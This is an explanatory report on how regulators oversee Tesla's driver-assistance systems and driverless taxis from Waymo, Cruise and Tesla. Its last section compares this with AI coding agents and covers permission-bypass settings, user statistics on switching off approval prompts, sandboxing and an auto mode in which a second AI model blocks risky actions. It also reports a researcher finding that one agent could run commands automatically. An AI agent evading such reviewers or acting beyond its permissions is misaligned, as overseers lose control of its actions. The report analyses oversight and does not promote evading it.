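NHTSA's defects office looks for patterns in owners' complaints, news reports and the crash reports that companies have to file. If it finds one, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for data. It then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with more technical testing and comparisons with other companies' cars. The agency must do this analysis before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*), and it typically finishes the analysis within 18 months (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*).

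If investigators find a safety defect, they usually press the manufacturer to recall the cars voluntarily. If it refuses, NHTSA convenes a panel to decide whether to force a recall, as Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. The manufacturer can challenge a recall order in court, where the government has to prove its case. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the fix works.

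NHTSA can prove a defect without showing that a part broke. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. This helps NHTSA with partial automation, since manufacturers can foresee that drivers will stop watching the road. But the agency still needs enough failures, and the clearest failures of driving systems are crashes.

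### What the Autopilot recall changed

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation on August 13, 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, and upgraded it on June 8, 2022. In October 2023 it began meeting with Tesla to discuss its tentative conclusions and Tesla's proposed software changes. Twenty-eight months after the investigation began, on December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla said it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" but wanted to resolve the investigation.

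The update had five parts, which NHTSA later described in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that automatic steering has switched off | A setting that makes the car slow more noticeably when this happens | Off by default in cars already sold |
| Autopilot works away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works there |
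| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later altered how sensitive this is |
| Drivers stop paying attention during a trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | Drivers can reoffend several times first |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher | Model 3 and Model Y only |

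The second change required more attention from drivers on unsuitable roads, but they could still use Autopilot everywhere they could before. Tesla could have blocked it on those roads, as the NTSB had asked, because its cars could already classify roads.

The suspension was probably the most useful change, because it lasts much longer than the earlier lockouts, which ended with the trip. But it reduces autonomy only for drivers whom the car repeatedly detects not watching the road.

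### Did the update work?

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009. By then it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. These fell into the same three groups as the 467 crashes in its earlier review, in almost the same proportions.

| Type of crash | Earlier review | Cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
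| Tesla lost grip in slippery conditions | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The update therefore doesn't seem to have solved one of the problems while leaving the others. It might have reduced all three equally or had no effect. Twenty crashes are too few to tell which, especially without knowing how far people drove with the update installed.

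NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera obscured and found that the update didn't change when the warnings began. This suggests that drivers who cover the camera get little benefit from the recall, but it doesn't rule out a benefit when the camera is unobstructed.

Some of the fix was also easy to undo. Owners had to find the new steering setting in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

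Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA said it would consider why Tesla had left them out. A recall obliges a company to notify owners and report how many cars it has fixed, whereas the company can release, change or withdraw an ordinary update with less scrutiny.

The query still appears to be open as of late 2026, more than two and a half years after NHTSA opened it, and no second Autopilot recall seems to have followed.

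### Recalls and repeat problems with Full Self-Driving

Tesla has recalled FSD over how it drives. In early 2022 the company disabled a feature in about 54,000 cars that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could break traffic rules at junctions or respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla paused the release of FSD to new users until that fix was ready, which briefly limited the system's spread. Both recalls made the cars drive more cautiously, but the driver's role stayed the same.

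One of the errors covered by the 2023 recall was driving straight from a turn-only lane. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by FSD, and the reports again included cars going straight from turn-only lanes. Either the recall had not fully fixed the problem or later software had brought it back.

The new inquiry covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light, in some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

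NHTSA is asking whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. In the crashes covered by the Autopilot investigation, an attentive driver often had time to act. But if a car waiting at a red light suddenly pulls out, even an attentive driver may react too late. Stricter driver monitoring would therefore not help much, and requiring the driver to confirm before the car goes would help more. Tesla had a similar requirement in 2020, when its traffic-light feature initially stopped for every light, even a green one, unless the driver told it to continue. A recall that restored this requirement would reduce the car's autonomy.

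By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to state, for each relevant software change, whether it would file a recall and, if not, why. As of late 2026, the case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, with no recall.

### Driving when the cameras can't see

The other major FSD inquiry concerns how the system performs in glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, with software to detect when visibility was too poor for them. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes and was reviewing six more incidents.

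In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. According to the same document, the fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

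The dates suggest that having to report a crash can prompt a company to work on a fix. But Tesla may have learned of the crash shortly before both events. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the seven-month gap doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rules.

In July 2026, NHTSA demanded more documents, with answers due on August 12. The inquiry doesn't appear to have led to a recall by late 2026. If it takes the typical 18 months from the upgrade, it will end around September 2027, almost three years after NHTSA opened it.

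### What Tesla changed in the meantime

While these cases continued, Tesla weakened some of its safeguards. In 2024 it changed FSD's poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any research on how the change affected drivers. Tesla may have been trying to reduce false alarms, but a driver who isn't watching the screen is less likely to notice a silent yellow message.

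Also in 2024, Tesla stopped requiring FSD drivers to keep nudging the steering wheel as long as the camera could see them watching the road. Nudging the wheel is poor evidence of attention, so this was not necessarily a step backwards, but a driver with both hands off the wheel may take longer to steer around something.

Tesla's public messages went further than its manual. In December 2025, a driver asked Elon Musk whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to justify this and 14 other statements by Musk and the company. Another was a post by Musk promoting a video in which, while FSD drives, someone makes espresso, leans the seat back until the wheel is out of reach and suggests taking a nap.

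In October 2025, the month NHTSA opened its inquiry into traffic violations, Tesla released a driving profile called Mad Max, which drove faster and changed lanes more often than the existing profiles. The number of drivers with FSD was also growing quickly.

These changes made the Autopilot recall much less important. NHTSA's 2024 letter about the recall excluded FSD from the systems under review, so the recall tightened supervision of a product that Tesla replaced with FSD about two years later.

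### What recalls do well

Software recalls reach cars quickly. Owners did not have to visit a garage for Tesla's Autopilot recall. Tesla had fixed about 1.82 million of the 2.03 million recalled cars by its first progress report in May 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). If NHTSA and Tesla had agreed to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, the same update could have reduced autonomy in most of these cars within five months.

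Recalls also work well when everyone agrees on what the product should do. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could fail and sent them a remote software fix. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). No customer wants heavier steering, so the company lost nothing by fixing it. Limiting where a car can drive itself, by contrast, removes something people paid for.

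An inquiry can help even without a recall. After several reported crashes, NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that moves a parked car by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in April 2026, after Tesla updated the software. The investigation found about 100 crashes but no injuries. Fear of a recall may also lead companies to make some products safer before selling them, though such cases are hard to identify.

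The best argument for NHTSA's inquiries may be that they force companies to hand over information. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA disclosed that Tesla had given it an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying only on cameras. NHTSA also demanded Tesla's monthly mileage with FSD, with Autopilot and with a person driving. With those figures, it could begin to calculate the crash rates that have been missing from the debate about Tesla's safety.

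### Slow cases and missing data

The public may never see those figures, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. The agency already publishes redacted crash reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) questioned how much people can learn from them. If the software version is redacted, an outside researcher can't tell whether a crash happened before or after a fix.

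A company that doesn't answer NHTSA fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about $10 million, around 1% of Stumpf's estimate of Tesla's annual revenue from FSD subscriptions. Penalties for a related series of violations are capped at about $139 million.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is especially important for problems that drivers can't diagnose. NHTSA learned of most incidents in the traffic-violation inquiry from owners' complaints, since anyone can see a car run a red light. It learned of all nine crashes in the visibility inquiry from companies' reports and the news media instead.

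In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing, although they must still report it if, for example, an airbag went off or someone went to hospital. The towing change saves paperwork, but minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone. Two months later, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time (Hawkins, *Tesla is dragging its feet in reporting FSD and Autopilot crashes*).

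NHTSA's slowness can hurt companies too. The agency took more than four years to close an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). During such a long case, a company may release many new versions of its software, and investigators have to work out which faults remain.

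A federal safety standard for partial automation would let NHTSA act earlier. American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can check whether they do without waiting for crashes. But no such standard exists, so NHTSA has to build a case about each design and then negotiate over the remedy. The company proposes the remedy and has a reason to choose one that customers will barely notice.

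## Have driverless taxi services been safer than supervised automation?

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest record of running driverless taxis under California's permit system, and it has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Researchers have found no such benefit from partial automation. Carmakers can sell partial automation anywhere in the United States without asking a regulator first, whereas driverless taxi companies in California need permission from two state agencies, which can later withdraw some or all of it. Waymo also uses better sensors than many private cars, drives only in approved areas and runs its own fleet, so removing the driver may not explain the difference.

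### How California grants and withdraws permission

The California DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Under rules the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company testing ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each phase. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. Approval covers a particular operating domain, and the company must apply again to expand it.

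To charge passengers, a driverless taxi company needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews how the company will protect its riders. Waymo began paid driverless service in San Francisco and part of a neighbouring county in 2023, and expanded to parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and San José in 2025. The DMV approved a much larger area in November 2025, and the commission allowed paid rides there nine months later, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys and that cities should have a say. The commission's staff replied that these matters were outside their review.

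The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car twice as dangerous would average about 0.4 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so it would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing a phase without one. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case and on what happens after launch.

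Until April 2026, California's DMV could respond to a problem only by suspending or revoking a permit, and it rarely did either. It can now shrink a company's fleet, area or hours, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a safety driver again, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can therefore reduce a service's autonomy without closing it, whereas Tesla's Autopilot recall did not reduce Autopilot's autonomy.

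Texas relies more on companies' own assurances. It required no special permit for driverless cars until 2026. Companies now attest that they meet the state's requirements, and Austin's role is largely limited to coordination and emergency preparedness, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). Tesla received its state authorization on May 24, 2026, four months after it started removing safety monitors from its taxis.

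### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, which GM controlled, had passed every stage of California's approval system before it failed. GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, with an interim target of $1 billion in 2025. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and been in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to shut the service down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

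On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a safe state, as Level 4 requires, but it made her injuries worse. A human driver who knew they had just hit someone would probably have kept the car still.

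Cruise showed regulators a video the next day. The DMV said the footage it saw ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The company also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and its early statements to journalists.

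The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide. It recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. Over the next year it agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

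The fines came to about 0.02% of what GM had spent. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, because without them it could not earn money from driverless rides in its main market.

There is some evidence that commercial pressure contributed to Cruise's failure. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that workers had to assist the cars remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. This suggests that Cruise expanded before its cars were ready. The pressure is less clearly connected to the crash, which began with a human driver's mistake and worsened because of a software error.

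### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with its estimates for human drivers in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
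| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

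Waymo also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures show the same 82% difference without any such adjustment, so the adjustment can't explain the whole result.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober, attentive person in a new car would do better than the average for this group, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate by how much. The age of the cars probably explains little of the gap, because Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims when the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for recent human-driven models.

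Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by city. Its injury-crash rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities, while its estimate for human drivers ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. An error in the human estimates could therefore change the overall figure considerably. But even in Los Angeles, where its advantage was smallest, Waymo had 65% fewer injury crashes than it estimated for human drivers.

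IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an outside check. Its researchers took companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

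IIHS used a different method from Waymo's and reached almost the same figure for injuries, which makes that figure more credible. Both analyses still depend on Waymo reporting its crashes and mileage accurately and honestly. Cruise's case shows that a company may not report honestly, although hiding injury crashes for years would be much harder than leaving a detail out of one report. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

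### Trouble on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In the following months, its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, and the company recalled more than 3,800 cars, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 robotaxis to fix freeway work zones glitch*. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and resumed them later in the year. Waymo had already pulled cars off the road over problems with flooded streets and school buses, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

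The freeway fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

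Waymo's low crash rate gave little indication of this problem. The company's crash estimates for human drivers leave out freeways, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone endangers workers but isn't counted as a crash.

Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order didn't apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It kept its city service running and planned to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV had in effect sent Waymo's freeway driving back to the first stage of the permit system. The DMV acted six days after the latest construction-zone incident and less than six months after similar ones in May. By comparison, NHTSA's Autopilot investigation took 28 months to produce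 a recall.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the Cybercab

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with a modified version of FSD. An employee rode in each car as a safety monitor, and Tesla began removing these monitors on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), written by a critic of the company, counts 43 crashes in Tesla's robotaxi reports to NHTSA through September. Nineteen happened with a monitor in the car and 24 without.

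Tesla's 24 crashes happened over nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 per million. This rate can't be compared directly with human crash rates, because companies report minor collisions that most drivers wouldn't. IIHS judged that only 22% of the reported crashes in its study were serious enough for a person to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have about 2.6 such crashes per million miles, compared with about 1.3 for Waymo and 4 for human drivers in the IIHS study. But NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so Tesla's share could well be higher. At 50%, its rate would be 6 per million, which is worse than the human rate.

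Injuries are a better measure, and they don't support Motorhead's title. The article mentions one injury crash among the 24, while human drivers would have had about seven over the same distance at the rates Waymo estimates. The injury crash was probably one in Dallas that The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises. A Model Y hit a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. One injury crash is too few to show whether Tesla's taxis are as safe as Waymo's.

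Some of Tesla's crashes also raise doubts about how well its cars drive alone. In five of the 43, an employee was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped or could not continue. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. Remote staff may advise a Level 4 system, but it should be able to reach a safe stop without one of them driving.

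On September 3, 2026, Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Zoox had obtained a federal exemption for its purpose-built taxi, as WardsAuto notes, whereas Tesla certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the day the paid rides began. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply to the car.

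Tesla's Cybercab crashed eight times in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the crashes happened during driverless service at about 5 mph or less, while the two that injured people happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The total of eight therefore makes the driverless service look more dangerous than the details suggest.

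NHTSA opened a second file on October 9 about a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos from social media and no crashes. The agency has to decide whether to grant the petition and investigate.

### What explains Waymo's advantage?

IIHS found a large reduction in crashes for Waymo's driverless taxis and no detectable benefit from partial automation, though nobody has compared the two in a controlled trial. The companies' own figures also suggest that Waymo is safer. Tesla counts 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one per 5.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have a crash that sets off one of their own airbags about once every 20 million miles. The comparison is rough because Tesla's figure includes highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, while Waymo's lower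 city speeds make an airbag less likely to go off.

| Product | Main sensors | Who decides where it runs | Who watches the road | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cameras, radar and lidar | Company, within its permits | System | 81–82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
| Cruise | Cameras, radar and lidar | Company, within its permits | System | No published mileage; lost its permits |
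| Tesla robotaxi | Cameras | Company | System | Too few miles to judge |
| Partial automation | Varies by carmaker | Mostly the driver | Driver | No benefit that IIHS could detect |

Better sensors are one possible explanation. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Radar and lidar should help in glare and fog, conditions in which NHTSA is investigating the performance of Tesla's camera-only cars. But good sensors aren't enough, since Cruise's cars had lidar, and so did the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The choice of sensors depends partly on the business. A taxi company can spread the cost of expensive equipment over thousands of paid rides, while a carmaker has to persuade each buyer to pay for it. Tesla has promised to sell the Cybercab for under $30,000.

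Easier roads are a weaker explanation. Waymo drives mostly in cities, where crashes are common, and it compares itself with people driving in the same areas. However, it has no data from heavy snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Its limited service area is a reason to doubt that its software would drive better than a person everywhere. But staying within that area also helps a driverless service keep people safe, so anyone deciding whether to allow the service can treat the limits as part of the product. Waymo's trouble on freeways suggests that the limits matter a great deal.

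Waymo has no driver to blame, so it also has a stronger reason to prevent crashes than a company selling partial automation. Its decision to stop freeway rides in three other markets fits this explanation. Yet Cruise had the same incentive, similar sensors and permits from the same agencies, and it still expanded too fast and then concealed what its car had done. Being responsible for crashes may encourage caution, but a company can still take risks if it expects a large reward for growing quickly.

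Judging driverless taxis by Waymo alone would therefore be misleading. Waymo has driven most of the miles partly because regulators removed a more reckless competitor. The evidence supports only the claim that a driverless service can be much safer than human drivers when the technology is good and a regulator can restrict it.

### Are the supervised levels the most dangerous?

Google had trouble with inattentive drivers before it ran a taxi service. In about 2013 it lent employees cars that could steer and control their speed on highways. The employees had promised to watch the road, but cameras in the cars recorded some of them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. Google dropped the product and concentrated on cars that wouldn't need a driver's help.

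Its decision reflects an argument that the middle levels of autonomy may be the riskiest, because the car works well enough for drivers to relax but still depends on them in an emergency. The crashes at Williston and San Antonio and the studies of distracted drivers are consistent with this argument.

The middle levels of automation are riskier only in comparison with a driverless system that is good enough to need no supervisor. IIHS found no benefit from partial automation, but that doesn't show it is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Even a distracted supervisor prevents some crashes, so telling drivers of today's cars that they could sleep would be a reckless way to solve inattention.

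Companies also need supervised driving to build a driverless system, and California requires it. The safety drivers in these tests are trained employees whose performance the company can monitor, whereas customers supervise partial automation. Employees get distracted too, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. But testing exposes the public only to the mistakes of a company's test fleet, while Tesla's supervised system is available to more than a million customers.

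## Are general AI agents under the same commercial pressure?

Companies that sell AI agents have the same basic incentive as carmakers, because customers pay to avoid work, including the work of checking what an agent does. The evidence is best for coding agents, which write and run software. Their makers advertise that the agents can work unattended for long stretches, and in 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent's default so that it no longer asks users to approve most actions. But many users had already turned off the checks themselves. People can also undo many of an agent's mistakes, unlike a fatal crash.

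### Selling unattended work

In 2025, two rival companies both promoted models that could work alone for hours. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had coded by itself for nearly seven hours. That September, OpenAI said GPT-5-Codex had worked independently for "more than 7 hours at a time" in testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5-Codex model to automate time-consuming coding tasks* (2025).

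By June 2026, Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, was promoting Claude Fable 5 as running for days "without intervention". On the sales page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic claims that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents working under its direction. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can resume a task on its own over several days or weeks, according to TechRadar's *Codex can now operate your computer alongside you*.

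These figures measure how long an agent runs, which is a poor guide to the quality or safety of its work. An agent may run for a long time because it is slow, and a seven-hour run may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Still, the products have apparently done what these claims describe, whereas Tesla used the name "Full Self-Driving" for something it hoped its cars would do. Companies also advertise other qualities, as OpenAI did when it promoted the speed, accuracy and judgment of GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September 2026.

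Charging by usage gives companies another reason to keep people from slowing agents down. Developers pay Anthropic $8 for every million tokens (chunks of text) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens per working hour, which costs the customer $8. Anthropic receives $32 if the agent spends half of an eight-hour day waiting for approval, $64 if it never waits, and $192 if it also works through the night.

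Subscriptions weaken this incentive, because when a customer pays a flat fee, more use raises the company's costs but not its revenue. But the heaviest users have to upgrade. OpenAI has offered Codex in plans at $8, $20 and over $100 a month, with higher usage limits on the more expensive plans and extra credits for sale.

Under both pricing methods, the customer pays whether or not the agent succeeds. If companies charged per completed task, they would bear the cost of failed attempts. But they would still want to remove approval prompts that delay completion, and the price wouldn't reflect any damage the agent did while completing the task.

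### Where each agent starts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let users turn approval prompts off, but they differ in what they set or recommend at the start.

| Agent | Starting or recommended setting | Setting with the fewest checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | A second AI model reviews actions | Bypass permissions |
| OpenAI's Codex | Asks before using the internet or leaving its workspace | Full access |
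| Google's Antigravity (early settings) | Often asks for review | Never asks for review |

Unlike Tesla, AI companies give their agents' riskiest settings names that make the danger clear. Anthropic's users can bypass the checks with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", and OpenAI calls its equivalent "danger-full-access". According to Agentpedia, an independent guide, Google labelled one of its settings "high autonomy, high risk".

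Of the two largest rivals, OpenAI now has the more cautious default. Its *权限* ("Permissions") recommends that users start with the mode that asks for approval, and they have to enable the other modes in the desktop app's settings before they can select them. But even the cautious mode asks about only a small share of actions, because Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed approval. OpenAI therefore relies partly on limiting what the agent can reach, rather than having a person check each step.

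Google recommended the "Review-driven development" setting for Antigravity, according to the guide *Google Antigravity*. But its launch page promoted the agent's ability to take in a user's comments "without stopping its execution flow". TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reported that PromptArmor researchers found the agent could run commands automatically under certain default settings.

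In a post on Google's forum, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, a user complained that Antigravity kept stopping for approval after they had set it not to, and called this a "competitive disadvantage" against a rival product, Cursor. One post is weak evidence of what customers in general want, but this kind of complaint would push a company to remove checks.

Claude Code sessions on Microsoft's cloud service, Foundry, also start with Anthropic's automated review. Anthropic chose that default, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft designs its own agents. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same programmers but chose different defaults, so competition hasn't forced every seller to the same level of autonomy.

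### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which found that Claude Code's longest turns, or uninterrupted stretches of work, had nearly doubled, also measured how often people let the agent run without any manual approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

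Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they were still supervising, by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to correct it, so the rate would probably rise even if they watched less closely. Not all the interruptions were about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing information or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

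A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions, and sometimes to more than 100. Even when people choose the goal, a mistake in how Claude carries it out can delete a database.

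By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without asking.

The 25% covers all users, while the 40% in the earlier study covers only the most experienced, so the difference doesn't show a decline. All the data come from one company and mostly concern programming, and Claude itself did much of the classification. The study of 400,000 sessions also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Agents that run without a person present probably have more autonomy than these figures suggest.

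The data show that customers remove checks without any pressure from the seller. Buyers who underestimated the risk would do this, but so would well-informed buyers who could easily fix mistakes in their work. Drivers who silenced Autopilot's warnings by resting a knee on the steering wheel also wanted more autonomy than the product officially gave them.

### Replacing approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic called these settings "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* and said they prevented people from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, the alternative it introduced, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that affect systems outside the user's own. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user.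 Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the normal setting within months.

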